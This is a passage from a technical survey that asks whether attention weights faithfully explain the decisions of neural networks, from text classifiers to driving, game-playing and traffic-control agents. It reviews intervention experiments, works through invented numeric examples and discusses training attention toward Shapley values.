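In their other experiments, they changed the weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was often small even when one word had most of the weight. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights favoured the word "waste" and the new ones favoured "was", but the network scored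 the review 0.01 with both. The diabetes records were an exception. Changing the weights did change the output when the network had found signs of diabetes, probably because a few words are strong indicators of it.

### Erasing the heaviest inputs

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer itself by importance, so the mixing of information in earlier layers could not count against attention. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the rest of the network again. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible answers.

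Serrano and Smith's results for single weights partly support using attention weights to measure influence. Erasing the input with the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were almost equal. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. In their main models, neither erasure changed the answer in roughly 84% to 90% of texts. They suspect this is because the texts contain redundant information. For example, several sentences in a question about sports may each be enough to identify the topic.

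They then erased inputs in ranked order, starting from the top, until the answer changed. With a good ranking, this should take few erasures. Ranking by attention took fewer than a random order, but often more than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In all 16 models that combined information across words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking took fewer erasures than the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In models that didn't, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

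Attention weights were informative but not reliable, and they worked best where each weight belonged to a single input that had not been mixed with others. This is encouraging for ego-attention, but in a driving agent, information can still bypass the attention layer, the weights still have no sign, and an input's influence still depends on its value vector as well as its weight.

### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter accept that the correlations are weak but reject the conclusion drawn from alternative weights. They object that Jain and Wallace invented these weights separately for each text, with no trained network that would produce them. They also argue that "existence does not entail exclusivity," meaning that attention provides one explanation, not the only one.

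Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention by training them with equal weights on every word. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. They excluded the news data, arguing that weights a network doesn't need cannot explain its output.

Next they trained a second network to imitate the first one's outputs on every text while keeping its attention weights different from the first one's. On film reviews, the second network reached an F1 score of 0.906, slightly above the original's 0.902. The distance between the two networks' weights, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, was on average more than half the largest possible value. These differences were large, though less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

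Finally, they gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. They conclude that the attention layer does learn something about which words matter during ordinary training.

### Which arguments go through

Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that one explanation does not rule out another. If either of two cars would make an agent brake, moving the weight from one to the other may leave the action unchanged, and both cars are still good reasons to brake. But a reader who takes a large weight as a cause needs evidence that the output depends on it, and a chart of the weights doesn't provide that evidence if other weights would have produced the same output.

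The search for alternative weights is weaker evidence than it seems, because weights that give the same output are almost guaranteed to exist. For example, the weighted average of the values 1, 2 and 3 is 2 whether the weight is split evenly between 1 and 3 or placed entirely on 2. In an ego-attention head with 15 vehicles, 14 weights can vary freely because the weights sum to 1, and the agent computes only three estimated rewards. That leaves at least 11 independent ways to shift the weights slightly without changing any estimate, to a first approximation. Random shuffling is better evidence because it doesn't choose the new weights to preserve the output.

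The complaint that no trained network produced the new weights also has limited force. Measuring whether one part of a network matters requires changing only that part, as Jain and Wallace did. Their new weights may well have produced averages that the later layers never received in training, which is a real weakness. The imitator avoids this problem, but it is a different network, so its weights cannot show what determined the original's output.

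The test with the simpler network is more a test of the data than of the original model. It shows that the weights identify words useful for the task, and a dictionary of positive and negative words might pass it too.

Replacing the weights also measures the influence of the weights rather than the words. If every hidden state contains information about "waste", the values are nearly alike, so the difference vᵢ − v̄ is small and shuffling the weights barely changes the prediction. Deleting "waste" from the review could still reverse it. The experiment therefore shows that the weights don't identify the cause, but not that the highlighted word had no influence.

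### When the network needs its weights

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) try to reconcile claims that attention does and doesn't explain a model's output. They prove that attention over a single text has the form of a gate, which scales each input by a factor computed from that input. They argue that such weights don't reflect a model's reasoning, but that attention can explain the output when the weights depend on a second text. Training with equal weights lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point on single texts, but by 41.8 points on a standard set of sentence pairs.

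Accuracy fell so far, from 75.7% to 33.9%, because the second sentence reaches the classifier in these models only through its effect on the attention weights. Fixing the weights cuts the sentence off completely, which leaves accuracy at about the level of guessing among three answers. The result shows that the network needs its weights, but not that the word with the largest weight was the most important.

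The argument about gates also goes too far, because a gate can strongly affect what the later layers receive, as the example with the vehicle's speed shows. The weights on single texts were poor explanations because changing them made so little difference, not because they had the form of a gate. The same researchers found that shuffling weights in transformers, which use self-attention, did substantial damage even on single texts.

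Tutek and Šnajder count it in favour of attention if changing the weights disrupts the decisions, because fewer alternative explanations then remain. This is a reasonable minimum requirement, but the sentence pairs show that a network can meet it simply because of how its parts are connected.

### Testing the sign

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the input with the largest weight lowers the model's confidence in its answer. They removed the input that an explanation ranked highest and counted a violation if the model's confidence in its original answer rose. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an input, since any one of them might disrupt the model's predictions.

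| Explanation | Violations, recurrent and convolutional models | Violations, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weight | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Weight times size of the value vector | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Weight times its gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

In transformers, the attention weights did barely better than chance. The weights came from the last attention layer of models that answer questions about images, so other tasks or layers might give different results.

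Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that the sign of the gradient explains only part of the gain from using gradients, although they attribute much of the gain to it. On restaurant and shop reviews, the violation rate fell from 31% to 16% when they multiplied the weights by the sign alone, and to 15% when they used only the gradient's size. On news articles, the size alone helped more than the sign. A likely reason is that the size changes which input ranks first, and an input with a strong effect on the chosen answer usually supports that answer.

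The test takes a positive weight to mean that the input supported the action. This is a strict reading, since someone might take the weight to mean only that the input mattered, for or against the action. For a driving agent, the strict reading is often the relevant one, because people use the charts to find the reasons for an action.

### Transformers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on transformers has mostly moved from reading weights to changing parts of the network. Kadem and Zheng describe experiments that remove whole attention heads by setting a head's output to zero or replacing it with its average. Most of the 144 heads in BERT, a widely studied language model, made little difference when removed individually. They warn that this doesn't make the heads unimportant, because two heads may do the same work and later layers may compensate for a missing one. They still consider attention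 charts useful for suggesting hypotheses to test by intervention.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a recent example of weights that don't distinguish success from failure. It studies language models that are told not to use a certain word and sometimes use it anyway. In the cases where most failures occurred, the attention mass on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The mass on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal and not a direct indicator of what information the model uses. But these figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a decisive difference in a few heads.

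Some researchers still defend attention as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and assigns attention weights to the sentences in the case description. To support using these weights as an explanation, the researchers remove the most heavily weighted sentences and check whether the prediction changes. This is the right kind of test if they also remove other sentences for comparison, because otherwise a change might only show that the model is sensitive to losing any sentence.

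### Influence on the action and on the return

A text classifier's answer doesn't change the next text it receives, but an agent's action changes the next state. An input can therefore influence the present action, the return (the total reward from then on), or both. Suppose an agent at an intersection fails to see one object for a single time step and then sees everything again. If its reward estimates are accurate, the cost is

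loss = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

where Q(s, a) is the estimated return in the full state s for the action a that the agent would normally take, and a′ is the action it takes with the object hidden. The figures below are invented.

| Hidden object | Estimates with it (slower, same speed, faster) | Estimates without it | Change of action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked truck | 7.0, 7.1, 6.9 | 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 | Same speed to faster | 0.2 |
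| Car about to cross | 4.0, 3.0, −1.0 | 7.0, 7.5, 8.0 | Slower to faster | 5.0 |
| Car close behind | 4.0, 3.0, 2.0 | 7.0, 6.0, 5.0 | None | 0 |

Hiding either the truck or the crossing car changes the action, but hiding the truck causes only a trivial mistake, while hiding the crossing car probably causes a crash. The car behind lowers the estimate for every action by 3, so it doesn't affect the choice. A large weight on that car might reflect its importance for predicting reward, which would mislead someone looking for the reason behind the action.

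Measuring the influence of the agent's observation also requires hiding an object from the agent, rather than removing it from the road. If the car behind is going to hit the agent whatever the agent does, removing that car from the simulator raises the return considerably, while hiding it from the agent leaves the return unchanged.

The measured influence of an input also depends on how long it is hidden. An agent that decides ten times a second may lose nothing if an approaching car disappears from its input for one step, because it can brake a tenth of a second later. If the car stays hidden for the whole episode, the agent may drive into it. Adding up the losses from hiding the car one step at a time would give almost zero and miss the crash. Long interventions are harder to interpret, though, because the agent's changed actions lead to different traffic, so the later weights come from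 different scenes.

Serrano and Smith note that testing whether an explanation is faithful requires no labelled correct answers, because a faithful explanation can describe a wrong decision. Researchers can therefore delete a car and compare an agent's actions without knowing which action was best.

Experiments that compare accuracy, such as training a network with equal attention weights, need labels. For an agent, the nearest substitute is the return, which varies with the traffic and must be averaged over many episodes. A lower average doesn't show which decisions went wrong, and a different action isn't necessarily worse.

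The highway agent of Wan and colleagues has continuous controls, so almost any deletion will alter its steering slightly. Researchers studying such agents can't count changed decisions as they do with a classifier, and have to choose how large a change matters. A one-degree change in steering may be harmless on an empty highway but dangerous next to a truck, so the same threshold won't suit every state.

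## What happens when the claim is tested by intervention?

A chart of attention weights can't show whether the heavily weighted inputs caused an action. Changing an input or a weight and running the agent again can give much better evidence. Researchers have done this with agents that play video games and with networks that predict how objects move. Their results seem to conflict because the experiments tested different claims: that an agent doesn't need its small weights, that a highlighted object influenced the action, that a person's explanation of the agent is right, or that attention improves performance.

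### Removing the small weights

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play Atari games. Convolutional layers turn the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Four attention heads each spread a total weight of 1 over the 540 cells and pass on only the weighted sum of the cells' values. A recurrent network receives the four sums and chooses the action, and its memory produces the queries for the next time step.

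In this design, all the information the agent gets from the screen passes through the weighted sums. This avoids one problem with Leurent and Mercat's driving agent, in which information about the controlled car can bypass the attention layer.

Mott and colleagues tested whether a reader can ignore the dark areas of an attention map. They set every weight below 10% of the largest weight in the same attention head to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and let the agent play without retraining it. They ran each of four games 15 times with the cut-off and 15 times without.

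| Game | Score with the cut-off, as a share of the normal score |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

They conclude that the cut-off does not hurt performance. The scores are consistent with that, but also with a modest loss. The average across the four games, weighted toward the more precise results, is about 93% ± 7%.

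This experiment tests sufficiency, and the result supports the claim that the agent can do without the information that receives small weights. It does not show whether each large weight matters, because the experiment removed none of them. An agent that put large weights on both the ball and a decorative border would pass the test even if the border had no effect on its play.

The cut-off may also have removed more weight than its name suggests. Suppose a head gives one cell a weight of 0.1 and a hundred other cells 0.009 each. The cut-off is then 0.01 and removes 90% of the total weight. Mott and colleagues show that some heads concentrate on a few cells while others spread their weight more widely, but they don't report how much of the total the cut-off removed.

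The game score is also a coarse measure. An agent could choose different actions at many time steps and still finish with a similar score, so the test doesn't show that the cut-off left individual decisions unchanged.

### An extra fish and a blurred screen

Two other experiments in the same paper come closer to testing whether attended objects influence actions. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and shoots at fish. Mott and colleagues inserted the image of a fish at a time and place where fish never appeared during training. They changed only the pixels, so shots couldn't destroy the fish. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. While the fish was still on the screen, the agent turned back and fired again.

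Because nothing else on the screen had changed, the fish must have caused the shots, and its influence must have passed through the attention layer. But it may not have passed through the bright cells. The recurrent layer before the attention layer can carry information from each cell to its neighbours at every time step, so other cells may also have contained information about the fish. Leaving the fish on the screen and setting the weights on its cells to zero would test this. The experiment also lacks a harmless object for comparison, and an agent that shot at anything new would have behaved the same way.

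The other experiment compares attention with a saliency map. The researchers let the agent play for more than 200 frames, blurred one small area of the last frame and measured

S = ½ · ‖π(X′) − π(X)‖²

where π(X) is the list of action probabilities for the screen X, and X′ is the same screen with the blur. Repeating this at every point gives a map of how strongly each area influences the action. They made a similar map for the agent's estimate of future reward.

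In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps matched the attention weights well by eye. One head matched the area close to the player, where blurring changed the action probabilities. Another matched areas further ahead in the maze, where blurring changed the estimate of future reward. An agent of this type uses that estimate in training but not when it picks an action. An area with high attention in the second head can therefore affect the reward estimate with almost no effect on the next move, much like a car that lowers the estimated reward of every action equally. Averaging the heads, as Benabdelouahad and colleagues do for their driving agents, would hide the difference between them.

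The match is evidence that attention weights can track influence in an agent without a bypass, but it rests on a visual comparison of the maps, with no correlation or count of cases where they disagree.

### Forty-six claims and three tests

Such experiments were rare when *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps, including attention maps. Among 90 papers, the review found 11 that used the maps to support claims about an agent's behavior, and it collected 46 claims from them.

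| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that offer an explanation | Claims with a further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object masking | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| All | 46 | 40 | 3 |

In one of the three tests, researchers suspected that an agent had memorised its route through Ms. Pac-Man. They placed an extra pellet next to the usual path. The agent ignored it and repeated its old moves, which supported the suspicion.

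Five of the nine attention claims come from Mott and colleagues. One claim is that the Space Invaders agent places "trip-wires", spots of attention on either side of its ship, and moves away when a bullet crosses one. Testing this would require placing bullets just inside and just outside these spots and comparing the agent's moves. The fish experiment addresses a more general point and is not on the survey's list.

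Atrey and colleagues also found claims that no experiment could refute, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. They recommend a fixed form for claims, stating which objects are salient, what this implies the agent has learned to recognise, and what behavior results. For example, a claim about an intersection might be that the car from the left has a large weight because the agent has learned to recognise cars on a collision course, and that the agent yields to them. This claim can be tested, because if it is true, the agent should stop yielding when the car turns away and everything else stays the same.

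### Moving the bricks, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this form by training agents on versions of Breakout and Amidar in which the researchers could change the game state as well as the pixels. The agents had no attention layer, and the heat maps came from gradients, perturbations and object masking. The results therefore concern the explanations people draw from heat maps and don't measure attention weights directly.

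In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. According to a popular account, trained agents dig a tunnel through the wall and then aim at it, and saliency maps do highlight the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the salient area should move with the bricks when they are shifted sideways. Instead, the tunnel's saliency fell when the bricks moved left and rose when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. This counts against the general claim that agents aim at tunnels, though the original map may still have been right about which pixels mattered in that frame.

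In Amidar, a maze game in which the agent has to avoid enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency changed over time almost as it did in normal play.

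They treat this as a failure of the maps, which it partly is, because the strength of the saliency didn't show which changes would do harm. But the maps correctly showed that the agent relied on the score, since changing the display changed the results. For the object-masking maps, the four correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were all weak, at most 0.27. They report in the main text that all but one of these correlations were insignificant, but by the p-values in the appendix, three were significant.

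The experiment with enemies is the most relevant to traffic. When Atrey and colleagues watched the agent play, nearby enemies seemed more salient than distant ones. Perturbation maps of 1,000 recorded frames showed a weak tendency in that direction, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies closer to the player or further away, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to +0.13, so distance alone apparently explained little of the pattern.

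Leurent and Mercat, and later Wan and colleagues, reported a similar pattern for attention weights on approaching cars. Changing a car's distance while holding the rest of the state fixed would show whether distance alone explains the pattern.

### Attention as a detector of physical influence

In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) studied the related question of whether the attention weights of a network that predicts an object's movement reveal when a robot arm's next action can influence that object. The correct answer is known for each state because the arm can move the object only when the object is within reach.

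The network models the environment, not the agent's policy. The influence in question is the action's effect on the object, whereas explaining an agent concerns the observed state's effect on its action. The experiment therefore tests the broader assumption that attention follows cause and effect, but a poor result doesn't refute the use of attention weights to explain a policy.

The detector uses a transformer trained to predict where the object will be next. Its three tokens are the state of the arm, the state of the object and the action. To get a single score, Seitzer and colleagues multiply the attention matrices of all layers and take the entry that links the action to the object, following an earlier method by Pitis and colleagues.

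Their own measure compares what would happen under different actions in the same state s:

C(s) = average over actions a of D( P(next position | s, a) ‖ P(next position | s) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. If the object ends up in the same place whatever the arm does, C is zero. If two actions are equally likely, and one is certain to leave the object alone while the other is certain to move it, C is ln 2, or about 0.69. The average is the mutual information between the action and the object's next position, given the state. A second network makes the predictions for 64 random actions, so the method intervenes on the action within a learned model.

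The researchers tested both detectors on a simulated robot arm and on a simple task with an object on a line. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen state with influence scores higher than a randomly chosen state without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | Object on a line | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1.00 | 0.97 |
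| Contact reported by the simulator | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Attention | 0.42 | 0.46 |

On the line, the AUC of the attention detector varied by ±0.31 across five training runs, so some runs ranked the states far better than others. With the robot arm, it varied by only ±0.06, and all the runs were probably close to chance.

Another figure in the paper confirms how little the attention detector found. Its best F1 score for the robot arm was 0.62. The arm had influence in 45.3% of the test states, so a detector that reported influence in every state would have a precision of 0.453 and a recall of 1, and an F1 score of

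2 · 0.453 · 1 / (0.453 + 1) ≈ 0.62

The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the transformer didn't receive the distance between the gripper and the object as a separate input, although it could have computed it from their positions. Multiplying attention matrices also leaves out the value vectors, which may be the main reason for the failure. A network can use a token's value vector to keep a useless token from affecting the output, without lowering its attention weight.

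### Naming the cause of an event

*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests a similar detector on a harder task. The detector is given a state and an outcome, such as the position of a block after a push, and must identify the objects that actually determined the outcome. The simulator records which objects touched, so the correct answer is again known.

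Their attention detector is a network trained to predict the outcome, with a penalty that encourages each head to focus on a single input. An object counts as a cause if its average weight over the heads exceeds a threshold. They compared the detector with gradients, a method that replaces an object's state with random values, and their own algorithm, JACI, which learns the smallest set of objects needed to predict the outcome in each state. For each method except JACI, they used the threshold that gave the best result.

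| Task | Attention | Gradients | Random replacement | JACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block past obstacles | 39% wrong | 22% | 41% | 13% |
| Simplified Breakout | 16% wrong | 10% | 35% | 3.6% |

On six of seven artificial datasets, the attention detector was wrong 43% to 50% of the time. On the seventh it was wrong only 9.9% of the time, but the inputs it was tested on were causes in fewer than 10% of cases, so a detector that never identified them as causes would have done about as well.

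Random replacement is an intervention, and it did worse than attention in both tasks in the table, probably because the random positions for a distant obstacle include some directly in front of the block. Those positions show that the obstacle can matter, even though it could not have affected the block from where it was. Chuck and colleagues criticize standard definitions of causation for the same flaw, since under them every obstacle in the room counts as a cause of where the block stops. The replacement values in an intervention therefore have to fit the question, and for an explanation of one decision they should stay close to what could have happened at that moment.

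### When attention improves performance

Work on traffic signals often tests whether attention is useful, which is easier to measure. In *AttendLight*, Oroojlooy, Hajinezhad and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for intersections of many shapes. One attention layer weighs the lanes in each phase (a set of movements that get a green light together), and another then weighs the phases.

The phase weights are the probabilities with which the agent chooses the next phase, so by construction they pass any test of influence on the action. They show what the agent is likely to do, but not why. A reader would take the lane weights as reasons, but in three of the 11 intersection layouts, some phases involve only one lane, and softmax gives a single lane a weight of 1 whether it is full or empty.

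Oroojlooy and colleagues report that, across 112 combinations of layout, phases and traffic data, average travel times were 46% shorter than with a fixed timetable and 9% shorter than with FRAP, another learned controller. The attention layers also let one network handle any number of lanes and phases. When the researchers trained a single policy on 42 of the cases and tested it on the other 70, travel times were on average 13% longer than with a policy trained for each case.

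These comparisons are between whole systems that differ in many ways. Replacing the learned lane weights with equal ones and retraining the agent better isolates the contribution of the weighting. If travel times rise, unequal weights help the controller. But the retrained agent may have learned to use its other layers differently, and its average travel time doesn't show whether the most heavily weighted lane caused any particular green light in the original agent.

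Mott and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on seven Atari games. They replaced the queries from the agent's memory with fixed, learned ones like those in Benabdelouahad and colleagues' driving agents. The median score fell from 541% to 275% on a scale based on human performance. In Seaquest, however, the agent with fixed queries scored 1,436% and the original design 28%. Elsewhere in the paper, the original design scores 547% on Seaquest, so a result for one game can depend heavily on the training run or its settings.

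### A test for a traffic agent

The driving studies described so far mostly record attention weights and compare them with the traffic. With a trained agent and a simulator that can restart from a saved state, researchers could also test the claim that the vehicle with the largest weight has the largest influence on the action. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an agent drives through an intersection. It makes a decision ten times a second, each time outputting probabilities for slowing down, keeping its speed and speeding up.

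1. Save 200 states, each from a different episode, so that the states are independent. Choose the moments at random and include episodes that end in a crash.
2. In each state, pick the vehicle with the largest weight, the one with the smallest, and one at random from the rest. Also pick the nearest vehicle, as a simple rival to attention. Leave out the agent's own car and any empty places in the list.
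3. Change each picked vehicle to values it could have had at that moment, for example by moving it up to 5 metres along its lane or altering its speed by up to 3 metres per second. Use the same range for every vehicle and make sure that none of them overlap.
4. Run the network on the original and the changed state, and calculate how far the action probabilities have moved.
5. Restore the original state and continue the episode with the real traffic unchanged, but let the agent observe the altered values for a while. Compare its total reward with that of a run without the alteration, using the same random numbers for the other drivers.

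The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes, works for action probabilities just as it does for attention weights. In one of the 200 states, the results might be as follows:

| Changed vehicle | Its weight | Slower, same speed, faster | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | |
| Car from the left (largest weight) | 0.55 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Car from the right (random) | 0.20 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.50 |
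| Parked car (smallest weight) | 0.03 | 0.79, 0.15, 0.06 | 0.01 |

For the car from the right, the distance is ½ · (0.50 + 0.15 + 0.35) = 0.50. A reader of the attention chart would have named the car from the left as the reason for slowing down, although the car from the right had five times as much influence. One such state refutes the claim that the largest weight always marks the largest influence. To find out whether it usually does, the researcher has to average over all 200:

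| Picked vehicle | Change in action probabilities | Loss of reward, altered for one step | Loss of reward, altered for 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Nearest | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Random | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Smallest weight | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Changing the most heavily weighted vehicle moves the action probabilities by 0.13 more than changing a random one. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.30 across the 200 states, its standard error is 0.30 / √200, or about 0.02, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. This agent's weights therefore carry information about influence. But changing the nearest vehicle has almost as large an effect, so the attention chart adds little to knowing which vehicle is nearest.

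An alteration that lasts one step barely reduces the reward. Over 2 seconds, however, false information about the most heavily weighted vehicle might raise the share of runs that end in a crash from 3% to 15%. With a penalty of 5 per crash, the additional crashes would lower the average reward by 0.12 · 5 = 0.60. The other 0.30 of the total loss of 0.90 would be reward that the agent misses by crashing or driving more slowly. Rewards are noisier than action probabilities. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is about 0.14. The loss of 0.90 is then clear, but the true loss for a random vehicle, estimated at 0.15, could easily be zero.

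A researcher who measured only rewards, as in the Atari cut-off test, would miss any vehicle that changes the agent's action but barely lowers its reward, like the parked truck in the earlier example.

Changing one vehicle at a time also misses redundant pairs. For example, changing either vehicle alone might give a distance of only 0.02, while changing both together gives 0.60. Repeating step 4 with the two most heavily weighted vehicles changed together could reveal such pairs.

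With ego-attention, the same experiment can test the weights, because deleting another car from the list is equivalent to setting its weight to zero in every head and rescaling the rest. However, deleting a car is a larger change than moving it a few metres, and an agent that has never encountered such sparse traffic may react oddly.

Testing a feature gate requires two runs for each change, one with the weights free to adjust and one with them held at their original values. The difference between the runs is the influence that the changed dimension has through the weights. In the earlier example with two base stations, speed had nearly all of its influence this way. Replacing a dimension with zero is a poor choice for either run, because to the agent a load of zero means an empty base station, not missing information.

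## Can an agent be trained so that its weights are consistent and faithful?

An intervention test can show that an agent's attention weights misrepresent what influenced its actions, but it doesn't correct them. Some researchers try to get better weights by changing how the agent learns. Sun and colleagues trained a feature gate to match Shapley values, a measure of importance from game theory. Fatehi and colleagues reward their agents for weights that score well on sparsity, consistency and faithfulness. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents STICA, an agent that reduces attention to objects it estimates to be irrelevant.

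### Shapley values with two features

Shapley values divide a result among the participants that jointly produced it. Each participant's share is the change in the result when it joins, averaged over all possible orders of joining. For an agent, the participants are the state dimensions, and a dimension joins when the agent can observe it.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a car that reads a direction and a distance from road signs. The car loses 1 point for each move and earns 10 for reaching the destination. At one junction, turning left leads to the destination, for a return of 9, and turning right leads off the map, for a return of −1. If the car follows the direction when it can see it and otherwise turns at random, its expected return is 9 with the direction and 4 without it, whether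 or not it sees the distance.

| Order of joining | Credit for direction | Credit for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Direction, then distance | 9 − 4 = 5 | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Distance, then direction | 9 − 4 = 5 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 0 |

A different car might be able to choose the correct turn from either the direction or the distance alone. Whichever is included first adds 5 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 2.5. Hiding one at a time would give both an influence of zero, as with two cars that are each enough to make an agent brake. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, point out this advantage of Shapley values for language models.

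With d dimensions, the Shapley value of dimension i is

ψᵢ = Σ over sets C without i of  |C|! (d − |C| − 1)! / d! · [ v(C and i) − v(C) ]

where |C| is the number of dimensions in C, and v(C) is the expected return when the agent observes only those dimensions.

### Pulling a feature gate towards Shapley values

Sun and colleagues' simulated network has five vehicles and three base stations, which by their description of the state gives 93 dimensions. The exact formula would need v for about 10²⁸ sets of dimensions, so they estimate the Shapley values from random sets. They do this at intervals during training, on a sample of states. They then scale the attention weights and the Shapley values so that each list sums to 1, and penalise the difference:

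L_explain = (1/d) · Σᵢ (α̂ᵢ − ψ̂ᵢ)²

L_total = L_DDPG + λ · L_explain

L_DDPG is the ordinary loss of DDPG, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train the agent, and λ sets how much the explanation counts in training. After training, the gate produces its weights immediately, with no need to compute Shapley values while the network is running.

If neither list contains negative numbers, L_explain can't exceed 2/93, or about 0.02, so it would have almost no effect if λ were small. Sun and colleagues don't report the value of λ they used.

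To test the weights, they changed each state dimension in turn, recorded how much the agent's output changed, and correlated these changes with the weights. The average correlation was 0.17 for a gate trained without Shapley values and 0.31 for one trained with them. The test measures something other than the training target, so the penalty didn't guarantee this improvement. But a correlation of 0.31 leaves about 90% of the variance in the effects unexplained, and an operator who ranked the inputs by weight would often misjudge their influence.

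Service quality also rose slightly. The satisfaction rate went from 78.0% to 80.13% for urgent messages and from 71.44% to 73.21% for high-speed data such as video. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that explainability also improves performance. They don't say how many training runs the figures come from, and two separately trained agents could easily differ by two percentage points by chance.

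### Why the target doesn't fit the weights

A state dimension that lowers the return can have a negative Shapley value, but an attention weight can't be negative. For values of 3 and −2, which already sum to 1, the closest possible weights are 1 and 0, so the harmful dimension looks irrelevant. A negative sum causes a worse error, because scaling the values to sum to 1 flips their signs. Values of −3 and 1 become 1.5 and −0.5, and the penalty pushes all the weight onto the harmful dimension. The sum is negative whenever the agent does worse with its observations than without them, which can happen early in training.

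The target also measures importance for the return, but readers of the chart usually want to know what determined the action. At another junction in Beechey and colleagues' example, the sign points right, but the routes to the left and right are equally long. The expected return is 8 whatever the car sees, so both Shapley values are zero and can't be scaled to sum to 1. The car still turns right because of the sign. For the car that reads only the direction, Beechey and colleagues calculate that the direction adds 0.5 to the probability of turning right and subtracts 0.5 from the probability of turning left.

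Sun and colleagues interpret their weights as reasons for the agent's actions. The vehicles' present and predicted positions had high weights, and the paper interprets a high weight on the next position as the agent's attempt to adjust in advance. Shapley values for the action would support this interpretation better, but the agent outputs 30 numbers at each step, which give a connection and an amount of spectrum for every pair of vehicle and base station. Each number would need its own list of Shapley values, and a gate has only one list of weights.

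The result also depends on how the agent is assumed to act when it can't see part of the state. Beechey and colleagues mostly fill in the missing values with ones that tend to occur alongside the visible values. This can give credit to a dimension the agent never uses, if it helps predict one the agent does use. Filling in the values independently avoids this, but it can create impossible states. A vehicle's present and next positions are closely related, so the choice of method could change their Shapley values considerably. Sun and colleagues don't specify which method they use.

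The paper says only that the sets are drawn at random, so it is unclear which value is the target. If every set is equally likely, the average is a Banzhaf value, which is related to the Shapley value but weights the sets differently.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that attention weights can't be Shapley values unless every token receives the same attention. Their proof treats total attention as the quantity to divide among the tokens, so it doesn't rule out training weights to match Shapley values for the return. But it does mean that any such match must come from training, because an attention layer doesn't produce one automatically.

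A more basic problem is that training can satisfy the penalty by changing the gate's weights without changing the agent's behaviour. Suppose the gate multiplies a base station's load by a weight of 0.1 and the next layer multiplies the result by 8. If the penalty raises the weight to 0.4, the next layer can lower its multiplier to 2, so the load is still multiplied by 0.8 overall. The load then looks four times as important, although its effect hasn't changed. Because the gate's weights vary from state to state, the later layers can't always compensate exactly, but they can undo much of the change.

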